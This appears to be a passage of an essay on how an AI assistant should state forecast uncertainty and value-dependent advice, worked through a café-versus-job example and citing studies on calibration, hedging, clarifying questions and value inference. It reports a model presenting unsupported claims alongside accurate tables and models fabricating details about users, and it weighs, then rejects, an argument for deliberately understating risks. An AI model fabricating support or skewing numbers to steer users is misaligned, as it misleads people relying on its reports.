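Open conjectures are an extreme test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on a task closer to office work. Six leading models answered each of 41 questions about invented financial documents three times and stated their confidence. When given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time.

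Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. On the same files, when it reported at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. When Sánchez mixed the relevant files in with many others, its average confidence in such answers was 93.5%, and 88.9% of them were right. Its answers with 80–89% confidence were less reliable, with only about 65% right in each condition.

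Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the harder condition came with at least 80% confidence. That figure is probably too high, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A provisional correction lowers it to about 50%, so confident errors are still common.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and honestly reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser would, and Gemini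 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the results are a reason not to assume that a small, cheap model's confidence is as well calibrated as that of a large model from the same company.

Older models were overconfident on average, which matters for forecasts. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found average confidence of 88% but accuracy of 79%. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. The researchers could compute the true chance from US life tables.

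For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' stated chance of success was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. For guesses within twenty years, the stated chance was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Like people, the models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Stated confidence tracked the true chance much more closely in models designed to reason at length, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

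So in the café case, an assistant should be especially suspicious of its confidence in precise predictions. "It will close within three years" is easier to get right than "it will run out of money in the second winter". The questions in these studies also had known answers or good statistics behind them. A forecast of one person's business from a budget has neither, so a good score on trivia doesn't establish that such forecasts come true about 60% of the time when an assistant gives them a 60% chance.

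### Why a hedge is hard to read

Even a well-calibrated estimate can mislead if the wording is vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

People hedge for several reasons, which makes a hedge hard to interpret. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be unsure, or may be quite sure and trying to be polite. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status and when the subject is serious, such as a bad financial decision. They also hedge to protect themselves, so that they have less to answer for if a claim turns out wrong.

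"The first years might be a little challenging" could therefore mean that the assistant doesn't know whether the café will survive, or that it expects the café to close but doesn't want to hurt the user or be blamed if the café does well. Readers try to allow for these motives. In one of the studies Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though both were equally common. They may have assumed that the speaker was softening bad news. A user who assumes the same about the café will hear a serious warning, while one who doesn't will hear that things should be fine.

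Language models learn from text that contains all these uses, and the word "might" doesn't show which one the writer meant. Later training can instead discourage hedging. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which score replies during training, gave hedged statements lower scores than plain ones. A model can end up sounding too sure about trivia and hedging too much when it has bad news for someone.

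Social setting alone can change how a model hedges. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed uncertainty in only one form, words or numbers, or didn't express it at all. In strictly hierarchical settings, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. Their calibration also shifted. These were older models, including GPT-4o mini, so the size of the effect may be different now.

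*Consistent but Miscalibrated* also acknowledges that it is hard to tell from a model's choice of words whether it is being socially appropriate in its caution or is poorly calibrated. Users face the same difficulty. If an assistant has good evidence that the café will probably close, a polite "might" understates that evidence. The assistant can be polite without changing the forecast, by acknowledging the work that went into the budget or by delivering the forecast kindly.

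### How readers respond to factual hedges

Hedges change how people respond to an AI's answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants were less confident in it and agreed with it less often. Impersonal hedges such as "there is an uncertainty, but…" had a weaker effect.

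*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Similar phrases also had different rates, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses. The order of similar phrases may therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be explained that way.

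Both experiments used questions with a right answer that participants could look up. A café owner needs to weigh a risk, which is closer to the task in *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025). Participants estimated house prices, saw an AI estimate with a range around it and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

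In the first experiment, with 80 people, the AI attributed its uncertainty either to natural variation in house prices or to gaps in its own knowledge. People relied on the advice less as the range widened, but the stated reason made no significant difference. In a second experiment with another 80 people, some saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty. Their average reliance fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, with no significant difference between the two kinds.

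Participants had completed tutorials and passed a comprehension check, so they presumably understood the distinction, but they didn't act on it much. In the café case, this suggests that the size of the range will affect the user more than an explanation of why it is wide. The explanation is still worth giving because the user can act on it. For example, if the assistant knows little about the street, the user can go and count passers-by.

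Holstein and colleagues also found that people revised their estimates less when those estimates already fell inside the AI's range. A needlessly wide range, such as "anywhere from 20% to 90%", will therefore include almost any estimate the user might have and give them little reason to reconsider.

More detail about uncertainty has mixed effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

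Shading the words raised agreement with the AI to 73%, compared with 67% in the group with no uncertainty information. People who saw scores for each step agreed no more or less often, but they followed fewer links and ran fewer searches. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Each version used a different display, such as a bar, a diagram or coloured text, so the format may account for some of the effects.

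People may have treated the detailed scores as a substitute for checking. An assistant discussing the café should probably state its uncertainty about the claim the decision depends on, that the café will close within three years, and tell the user how to check it. Separate percentages for the coffee price, the weather and the lease could make the reply look thorough without making it more reliable.

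### The case for understating the facts

If people rely so heavily on confident statements, an assistant might have a reason to sound less sure than it is. Suppose a user treats "60%" as near certainty because it came from an AI. An assistant whose real estimate is 60% might leave this user with a more accurate belief by saying "45%". On this view, honesty is about what the listener ends up believing, and a speaker who knows that listeners exaggerate what they hear should allow for it.

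The number of users strengthens the argument. A friend who is too gloomy about cafés discourages one person, but an assistant with the same bias could discourage thousands with the same bad forecast. Understating every warning would limit that damage.

Some of this is an argument for better estimates. When GPT-5.6-sol reported 98.5% confidence, it was correct about 83% of the time, so reporting 83% for such answers would be a correction. An assistant should make such corrections wherever it has evidence for them. Understating, by contrast, means reporting a number that the assistant believes is too low.

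The user would then decide based on false information. In the original café example, lowering the failure risk from 60% to 40% moves the flip point from 0.47 to 0.38. About 15% of users in the assumed range have a value weight between those two points. If they believed the assistant, they would open the café even though keeping the job suits them better. They would lose fairly little, at most 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1, because their value weights are close to the flip point.

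The harm is greater for the second café, where the risk is 95% and the user has borrowed against their home. If the assistant wrote that the café "might struggle" and the user took this to mean a 60% risk, the flip point would fall from 0.85 to 0.60. About a third of users in the range would then open the café, which would be the wrong choice for all of them and leave them up to 0.23 worse off.

The assistant has still pushed these users towards opening the café, using a number they would reject if they knew how it was chosen. That is undue influence, whereas the real forecast would at least give them a reason they could examine.

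Understating also assumes that readers overreact by a predictable amount. In the second experiment by Holstein and colleagues, average reliance on the most uncertain advice was 0.18, but the median was 0. Many participants ignored the advice, while others still moved towards it. Understating a serious risk enough to correct those who overreact would make those who already ignore uncertain advice even less likely to heed it.

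If an assistant said a plan had a 40% chance of failing both when it believed 40% and when it believed 60%, users would eventually notice and start adding to every number. They would then overestimate the risk of plans that do have a 40% chance of failing. The assistant would have to understate even more to get the same effect, and its hedges would become less and less informative.

There is some indirect evidence that this happens with words. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) notes that Japanese speakers use hedges more routinely than English speakers. In the paper's tests, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think". Bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation, as if they took the Japanese hedge mostly as politeness.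 This suggests that people discount hedges they expect to hear anyway, but Japanese and English differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that an assistant's hedges would lose their effect through repetition.

One worry behind the argument still holds despite these replies. Ulmer and colleagues point out that users may think a machine's number is better grounded than it is. The assistant can address this by giving the range and explaining where the number came from, and it can be much more reserved about its verdict than about its forecast.

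### The same forecast for a plan the assistant likes

In the café case, the assistant should state the risk of closing, its range and its basis the same way whether or not it likes the plan. It could write: "I'd put the chance of the café closing within three years at about 60%, and probably between 50% and 70%. That's based on your rent, your expected takings and figures for small restaurants generally, but I don't have figures for this street."

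The basis an assistant gives for a number has to be real. While preparing the paper on financial documents, Sánchez found that Fable 5 had presented accurate tables alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design, with no obvious change in tone. An assistant could likewise give a correct 60% with an invented source. It should cite figures the user can look up, or say that the number is its own rough judgement.

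To check for bias, the assistant can imagine the same budget from someone whose plan it would welcome, such as a person leaving a job that is making them ill. It should describe the risk the same way for both plans. "A 60% chance of closing" and "a 40% chance of surviving" are equally true but may leave different impressions. If the assistant uses the first for plans it dislikes and the second for plans it likes, its preferences are biasing how it presents the forecast, even though the numbers are correct.

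New facts should still change the estimate. If the user says the landlord has cut the rent by a third, the assistant should recalculate. The user's twenty-year wish to run a café is a reason to reconsider the verdict, but not the 60% estimate.

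## Finding out what the user values

An assistant can research the failure risk, but it can't look up *w*, the weight this user puts on independent work as opposed to security. It can ask the user, infer *w* from what the user has already written, or admit it doesn't know and leave the verdict open.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when a possible answer would change the verdict. In the original café case, the assistant needs to know whether the user's *w* is above or below the flip point of 0.47. Asking "How important is independence to you?" probably won't help, because nearly everyone planning a café would answer "very". A more useful question is "How high would the risk of closing have to be before you'd rather keep your job?"

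Suppose the user answers that they would still try it at a 90% risk of failure. On the scores used earlier, someone who finds the two options equally good at that risk has a *w* of about 0.60, so this user's *w* must be at least 0.60. If the assistant keeps its original upper limit of 0.8, *w* is between 0.6 and 0.8. Throughout that range, opening scores 0.14 to 0.35 higher than keeping the job on the scale from 0 to 1. An assistant that had called the plan a mistake should withdraw that verdict but still give the failure risk as 60%.

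This answer would settle the matter even if the assistant's scores were wrong, because someone who would accept a 90% risk of closing, knowing that closing means losing most of the savings, would also accept a 60% risk.

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have measured the benefit of a question by its "value of information". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to AI agents in *Value of Information*. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be, on average, after hearing the answer, and subtracts its estimate of how good its best choice is now. It asks only if the difference is larger than the burden of answering on the user.

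For the café, suppose the answer will place *w* between 0.2 and 0.4, between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.6 and 0.8, with equal probability. Without an answer, the assistant's best guess is 0.5, where opening is better by 0.03. Only an answer in the lowest range would favour keeping the job, which is better there by 0.18 on average. That answer has a one in three chance, so the question is worth about 0.06. This is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it easily justifies a minute of typing when someone's savings are at stake.

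By this measure, the same question has no value for the second café, because no plausible *w* would make opening the better choice. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that asking has no positive information value if the answer wouldn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of any action. The assistant can also learn something from an answer that is of no use to the decision. If the assistant already knew that *w* was above 0.6, learning that it was above 0.7 wouldn't change the advice.

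Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of the alternatives was to ask whenever the agent's confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to household tasks with simulated users. Its agent reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when they reasoned more, so more reasoning doesn't reliably make a model ask when it should.

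The rule also favoured acting without asking when users could easily correct the result. This works less well for advice. A user will complain about finding the wrong mug on the table, but one who gives up a café because an assistant called it a mistake may never find out that the assistant misjudged their priorities.

### Asking the user or checking the world

The assistant may be missing information about the world rather than about the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* describes an agent that chooses at each step whether to act, clarify something with the user, or verify something by consulting databases and rules.

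To decide whether the agent should ask the user or gather more facts about the world, a language model writes several guesses at what the user wants and estimates how likely the agent would be to take each possible next action under each guess. If different guesses lead to different actions, the agent needs to ask the user. If the agent would be unsure what to do even after settling on one guess, it needs to gather more facts.

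Here is how this might work for the café, with invented numbers. The assistant imagines five users. For three of them, it would advise keeping the job with 90% probability, and for the other two with 10%. The average is 58%. The method measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

uncertainty about the user = entropy of the average − average entropy for each imagined user

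With natural logarithms, this gives 0.680 − 0.325 = 0.355. The other 0.325 is uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew which user it was talking to. The researchers set a threshold for each kind of uncertainty, and the agent deals with uncertainty about the user first, because the user's goal may determine which facts are relevant. A user who wants a meeting place for neighbours needs to know who lives nearby, while one who wants to retire early needs to know the profit margin.

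A small model then writes the question. The researchers trained it on 500 retail customer-service conversations, rewarding each question by how much its answer raised the probability of the user's true goal or the correct next action. They did not train the system's other models, and they tested the system on 165 retail and airline tasks.

| Method | Average success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
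| Basic agent | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only ask the user | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can only check the world | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Model prompted to choose between them | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Full method | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Success rates were low partly because the main agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. Choosing the right source helped with both models, but only slightly more than prompting a model to choose.

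In an analysis of 19,022 steps from such tasks, 89.1% of the missing information concerned the world and 10.9% concerned the user. An airline's database contains most of what its agent needs, so the split may be very different for personal decisions. Working out what a customer means by a "later" flight is also much easier than finding out what someone would give up for a café. The method can only detect disagreement among goals the model generates. If all five imagined users care about money, the method will give the assistant no reason to ask about the neighbours.

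### What people want when their preferences are unclear

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied how people want an assistant to use what it knows about someone's preferences. They collected 500 dialogues in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian. In some, the user had clearly stated a preference. In others, the user had changed their mind or the evidence had become ambiguous, as when someone who prefers savoury food mentions exploring bakeries. For each dialogue, three judges chose between replies that used different strategies.

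| Assistant's strategy | Clear preference | Uncertain preference | Changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

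When the preference was uncertain, the judges chose asking, checking or offering options 82% of the time, split almost evenly among the three. So they rarely wanted the assistant to act as if it knew the preference, though they didn't insist on a question. But the judges were reading other people's conversations, and a preference for savoury food is much simpler than a trade-off between savings and independence.

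Dey and colleagues then built a larger benchmark of about 25,000 turns and tested eight models, from GPT-5.4 to small open ones. The models picked a reply with a suitable strategy 82.4% of the time for uncertain preferences when choosing between ready-made replies, but they used a suitable strategy only 36.9% of the time when writing their own. Most often, they acted on the old preference.

Instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably get models to choose the strategy people preferred in each situation. They tended to make models more cautious in general, even when the preference was clear. The models could carry out a strategy on 95% of turns when told which one to use, so the difficulty lay in choosing it. Training four open models to match their strategy to people's preferences raised their average score from 48.0% to about 66%. An assistant may therefore be able to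 recognise that it doesn't know a user's priorities and still reply as if it did.

### Inferring values from context

The café user has already supplied some evidence of what they value. They have drawn up a budget, and they may have mentioned that they have wanted a café for twenty years. Inferring values from this evidence saves the user from answering questions about things they have already made clear. But an assistant that relies on inference also tends to take a user's silence about something as a sign that they don't care about it. A budget is about money, so the assistant may conclude from it that the user cares mostly about money.

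*Value Faces* (2026) reports that models rating people's values from conversations gave low ratings to values nobody had discussed, unless the models had a "no data" option. In *AI and My Values* (2026), profiles inferred from chats agreed moderately well with questionnaire results, but one participant received a low rating for a value that had never come up. The model's explanation was that he didn't really think about it, and he began to accept this as true of himself.

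More information about the user can make the problem worse. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tested five models on 30 requests for advice from invented people. Giving the models a short summary of the person raised the share of replies with fabricated information from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. With the summary, the models also mentioned fewer relevant unknowns.

As a remedy, they tested a list of six areas of a person's life, such as finances, past attempts and feelings, with missing information marked as unknown. When this list was added to the summary, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned 4.2 unknowns per reply, up from 2.2. Its replies were slightly less useful at first because it asked questions instead of answering. Once it had the answers, an AI judge rated its advice a little more useful than with the summary alone (3.67 against 3.61 out of 5), so the main benefit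 is probably safety. However, the list could encourage an assistant to collect more personal information than it needs.

The assistant may not need a long profile of the user. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) concludes that choosing the values relevant to a request matters more than how much the model knows about the user.

### The values a model assumes by default

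An assistant that gives a verdict without asking what the user values, or finding evidence of it in the conversation, has to make an assumption about those values. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums to look for such assumptions. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option. Then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each chose an option for each dilemma, without explaining why.

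The researchers grouped the values into four families and counted how often each model favoured one family over another. All three models favoured exploration and growth over security and stability, and even more strongly over kindness and personal connection, which came last. They favoured growth and achievement about equally. The most common conflict in the career forum was between stability and growth, much like the choice between a job and a café.

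These three models more often favoured the opposite of security by default, although it seemed possible earlier that a model had learned from its training to value security as a typical adviser might. The forced choices don't show how strongly a model would press its preference in a conversation, and Shin and colleagues found that newer models gave little support to borrowing money to expand a struggling online shop. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* also describes models' defaults as prosocial, and found it harder to steer models towards self-enhancement, meaning personal success and power. A prosocial default doesn't fully match the result from the Reddit dilemmas, where connection came last.

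No single correction is likely to remove these defaults. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that their strength differed between the two value trade-offs it tested. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which models often disagreed with one another about everyday dilemmas. The café owner might therefore get a different verdict from another company's assistant.

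Even an assumption that is accurate for most people can mislead. Suppose 70% of people who plan to open a café would regret never trying. An assistant that tells every such user "You'd regret not trying" will be wrong about the other 30%, and users can't tell from the reply which group they are in. The word "you" makes a fact about other people sound like something the assistant has learned about the user.

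### Disagreeing on the user's own terms

Once an assistant knows something about the user's values, it can use them in its objection. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to advice that is based on their values but differs from the decision those values seem to favour.

The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, each with two options that served opposing values, and saw replies from three AI advisers. The researchers used each person's scores to decide which option that person's values favoured.

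One dilemma is close to the café. A corporate finance manager with a family has to choose between staying in the job and leaving it for an art residency. Someone who ranked self-direction above security would have seen these replies, shown here in shortened form, alongside how often participants chose each adviser across all eight dilemmas:

| Adviser shares | Advice | Reason given | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
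| Decision and values | Take the residency | You can shape your own life | 31% |
| Decision only | Take the residency | Work that keeps you healthy protects your family | 29% |
| Values only | Stay in the job | You decide when and how to start an art career, not a deadline | 40% |

Participants chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the adviser that shared only their values more often than the one that shared both their values and their decision, by 8.3 percentage points, and more often than the one that shared only their decision, by 10.1 points. Both differences were statistically significant. This may be because people want an adviser to show them an alternative, provided the adviser takes their priorities seriously. In the café example, this suggests that a user who cares most about independence might welcome an objection about independence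 more than a lecture about pensions.

But sharing the person's values wasn't enough by itself. When two advisers recommended the favoured option, participants chose the one with matching reasons about as often as the one with other reasons. They may have had trouble telling the two advisers apart. In an earlier check, readers rated how different the reasons were in pairs of replies with the same recommendation, and the average was only 3.0 out of 5.

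The "opposite" option was the opposite of what the questionnaire predicted, not of a choice the participant had stated. About 88% of participants ranked caring for others and fairness above achievement and power, so in half of the dilemmas the values-only adviser gave most participants caring reasons to choose the more self-interested option. For example, it recommended charging a friend a fee to prevent resentment. Some participants may have wanted to choose that option anyway and liked having an unselfish reason for it. The preference for this adviser was stronger in these dilemmas than in the others.

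The preference also faded when participants considered the advisers for new tasks without seeing what they would write. The adviser that shared both gained 12.9 points on the values-only adviser, and no adviser had a clear lead. Participants declined to use any adviser in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% of those about letting one draft a message, and 38% of those about letting one act for them. Participants with stronger value priorities were more likely to decline in the consulting and drafting choices.

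The study measured which adviser people preferred, so its results don't show whether anyone reconsidered a decision or chose well. The researchers had a language model use each value to argue for both options, and other readers usually recognised the intended value. If a model can make either option seem to follow from the user's own values, a sincere objection may be hard to tell from a manipulative one.

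The café calculation provides a partial check. In the original case, opening the café greatly raises the average score for independence, so an assistant that cited independence as a reason not to open would mislead the user. In the second case, most of that gain disappears, and the assistant could honestly say, "If you want to be your own boss, this plan probably won't get you there."

### When the user isn't sure either

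All of this assumes that the user can give a reliable answer. Some people don't know what they want, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes how the conversation itself can shift their priorities. The assistant should therefore treat an answer as a range. If the user seems to care about independence and security about equally, *w* might lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Opening would then be the worse choice for about 36% of users in that range, but worse by at most 0.08, so the two options are close for this person.

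Users can also be mistaken about their values, but what looks like such a mistake is often a mistake about facts. A user who hopes a café will leave more time for their children may not have thought about its opening hours, and the assistant can point this out as confidently as it would any other fact. It has much less reason to say that a user doesn't really care about independence because they have stayed in the same job for fifteen years, since they may have stayed to pay for someone's care. The assistant can ask about the apparent conflict, but the example of the participant who accepted a model's account of his values shows why it shouldn't supply the explanation.

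Sometimes the user's values conflict, and they want the café and the savings equally badly. Asking about *w* can't resolve that, but a new option might. Suppose the user could keep the job and run a weekend coffee stall, scoring 0.45 on independence and 0.75 on security. That would be better than the job alone for anyone with a *w* above 0.17, which includes everyone in the assumed range, and better than opening the café for anyone with a *w* below 0.59. The assistant could recommend the stall over keeping the job alone without knowing *w*, and a few months of weekends might help the user find out how much they like running a café.

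## Wording an objection that reports both

An assistant has to state both its forecast and how far its verdict depends on the user's values in a reply that someone will read in a minute or less. Doctors who write treatment guidelines have a similar problem. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which gives each recommendation two separate grades.

The first grade is the certainty of the evidence, which can be high, moderate, low or very low. The second is the strength of the recommendation, which is either strong or conditional. Some guideline authors write "weak" instead of "conditional".

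Bos, Hellemons and colleagues (2026), in *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, explain what the second grade means for patients. All or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, and the clinician should take the time to find out which choice fits the patient's values. Strong recommendations begin with "we recommend" and conditional ones with "we suggest".

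Hirschfield, Dyson and colleagues (2018), in *The British Society of Gastroenterology/UK-PBC primary biliary cholangitis treatment and management guidelines*, write that a weak recommendation is more likely when the benefits only narrowly outweigh the harms, the evidence is poor, the treatment is expensive, or patients' values vary or are uncertain. Silva-Jr, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, note that a recommendation can be weak even with moderate or high-quality evidence if patients' values vary.

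Suppose, for example, that the café's risk of closing is 95% and the scores stay as they were in the original example. The flip point is then about 0.62, so keeping the job is better for about 69% of users in the assumed range. Opening the café is still better for the other 31% or so, even though it is almost certain to close. In GRADE's terms, the advice to keep the job is conditional.

| Version of the café | Risk of closing | Users better off keeping the job | Matching advice |
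|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60% | 45% | None, or a weak recommendation to open |
| Higher risk, original scores | 95% | 69% | Conditional recommendation to keep the job |
| Higher risk and borrowing against the home | 95% | 100% | Strong recommendation to keep the job |

The grades can also differ in the other direction. Bos and colleagues strongly recommend the drug tacrolimus over cyclosporine, an older drug, to prevent a chronic loss of function in transplanted lungs. Four trials with 662 patients gave moderate certainty that tacrolimus makes this condition less common. The evidence about survival and loss of the transplant was weaker, so the overall certainty was low. Bos and colleagues still made the recommendation strong because of the moderate evidence about the condition itself.

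A patient who heard only "low certainty" wouldn't know that the doubt was mostly about survival. An assistant should therefore state its confidence in each claim separately. It may be only moderately sure that the café will close, but very sure that most of the savings will be gone if it does.

GRADE is less helpful for the other half of the reply because the second grade combines several reasons. A reader who sees "weak" can't tell whether the reason is cost, thin evidence or differences in what patients want. Silva-Jr and colleagues, for example, advise treating conditional recommendations with low certainty as options for selected patients, particularly in centres with the right expertise and resources, which has little to do with anyone's priorities.

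The wording varies too. Hirschfield and colleagues define a strong recommendation as one that "most" informed patients would follow, whereas Bos and colleagues use "most" for a conditional one. Hirschfield and colleagues also write "we suggest" in a recommendation about when to do a liver biopsy, but grade it as strong. If specialists use these phrases inconsistently, a café owner is unlikely to hear much difference between "I'd recommend keeping your job" and "I'd suggest keeping your job", so the assistant has to say what its advice depends on.

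### The parts of a reply

An objection to the café needs up to five parts:

1. The forecast, with its range and where it comes from.
2. What each outcome would mean for each of the user's aims.
3. The value on which the verdict turns.
4. A conditional verdict, covering both sides of that value.
5. Something that leaves the decision with the user, such as a question.

Assistants can easily skip the second part and go straight from "60%" to advice. But the user needs that part to see why the forecast matters, and much of it is factual. An assistant can work out from the budget that the café's closing would use up the savings, but not how bad that would be for the user.

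For the third part, the assistant has to translate the flip point into a question people can answer about themselves, since no user knows their *w*. In the original case, the verdict depends on whether some time running a café is worth a probable loss of most of the savings. If they say the two matter about equally, the assistant can tell them it's a close call, because at equal weights opening is better as long as the risk of closing is below about 67%.

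The conditional verdict can be firm even when the forecast is uncertain. For a user whose *w* is 0.3, keeping the job is better on the original scores at any risk of closing above about 21%. The assistant puts the risk between 50% and 70%, so even a large error in its forecast wouldn't change the advice. It can say "If security matters a lot more to you, keeping the job is the better choice" with more confidence than it has in its 60% estimate.

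For a user whose *w* is 0.7, opening is better even if the café is certain to close, because independence after a closure scores 0.6. For someone who would find closing humiliating, that score is 0.2, and opening a café that was certain to close would gain nothing. "If you'd be glad to have run it even if it closed" is therefore a better condition than "if independence matters more to you", because it includes the assumption that the verdict relies on.

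The assistant should give both conditionals, one for keeping the job and one for leaving it. "If security matters more to you, keep the job" is true, but on its own it gives the user only a reason to stay.

The assistant can leave out the third of the five parts when no plausible answer about the user's values would change the verdict, as with the loan against the home, or when the user has already given that answer. Someone who has said they would try the café even at a 90% risk doesn't need to hear "it depends how much security matters to you".

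The forecast should usually come before the value question, since people can't say whether a risk is worth taking until they know how big it is. The assistant can still ask about the user's aims earlier in the conversation.

### Which claim a hedge covers

The scope of a hedge is the claim or claims it applies to. In "I may be wrong, but this could fail", the scope is unclear. The assistant may be unsure whether the café will close. It may be fairly sure the café will close but unsure whether that would be so terrible for this user. Or it may be hedging only to be polite. "Could" doesn't help, because it fits a risk of 5% as well as one of 95%.

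An assistant could say, "The failure risk is about 60%; whether that is worth it depends on how much you'd mind losing the savings." The word "about" applies to the number, and "depends" applies to whether the risk is worth taking. The user can disagree with either half without guessing what the assistant thinks about the other.

Some sentences blur the two questions without sounding vague. Suppose the assistant believes that the café has a 60% chance of closing and that this user has a 50% chance of regretting the attempt if it does. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that the café closes and the user regrets opening it, so "There's about a 30% chance you'll regret this" would fairly summarize the assistant's beliefs.

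A single averaged probability of regret would still mislead almost everyone who heard it. The risk of regret is 60% for users who know they would regret a closure and zero for those who know they wouldn't. The assistant has averaged the two groups, and the user, who may well know which group they belong to, can't work out their own risk from the average. "You'll probably regret this" has the same fault and gives the user no number to question.

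It's especially hard to tell which claim a hedge limits when it comes at the beginning or end of a reply. A closing line like "Of course, it all depends on your situation" could apply to everything before it, including the rent. It's clearer to put each hedge in the same clause as the claim it limits and to name the missing information.

The assistant can decide where a hedge belongs by asking what would remove it. If more evidence would help, such as a morning spent counting passers-by, the hedge belongs with the forecast. If only the user's answer about what they value would help, it belongs with the verdict. If nothing in particular would remove it, the hedge is probably there only for politeness, and the assistant can drop it.

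### Three replies to the café user

The user has shown the assistant the budget and asked, "Good idea?" The first reply hedges everything:

> I may be wrong, but a café could be a bit difficult at that rent, though lots of people make it work. The decision depends on what matters to you.

The assistant has estimated a 60% risk of closing, but nobody could infer that from "a bit of a challenge". The reply doesn't mention the savings. "I may be wrong" could apply to the rent, the risk or the whole subject of cafés. The last sentence is true, but it would be true of almost any decision, and it doesn't name anything the user might want to consider.

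The second reply has a good forecast:

> There's about a 60% chance that the café will close within three years and you'll lose most of your savings. Giving up a secure salary for those odds would be reckless, so I'd keep the job. Of course, it's your life and your values.

By using the word "reckless", the assistant assumes that the user shares its view of the risk, but on the original numbers, about 55% of users in the assumed range would do better to open. The last sentence looks like a value flag, but it comes after the verdict and doesn't tell the user which values would change that verdict. Someone who has wanted a café for twenty years won't learn from this reply that the assistant's own reasoning might favour opening in their case. This reply may do more harm than the first, because the carefully estimated number makes the verdict look equally careful.

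A sound reply could go like this:

> I think the café has about a 60% chance of closing within three years, and probably between 50% and 70%. That's based on your rent, your expected takings and figures for small restaurants generally, but I don't have figures for your street. If it closed, you'd lose most of your savings, but you'd have had some time running your own place. I can't tell from the budget whether opening it would be worth that risk to you. If you'd be glad to have run the café even if it closed, and could live with rebuilding your savings, I think opening it makes sense. If losing the savings would bother you more than never having tried, I'd keep the job. Which sounds more like you?

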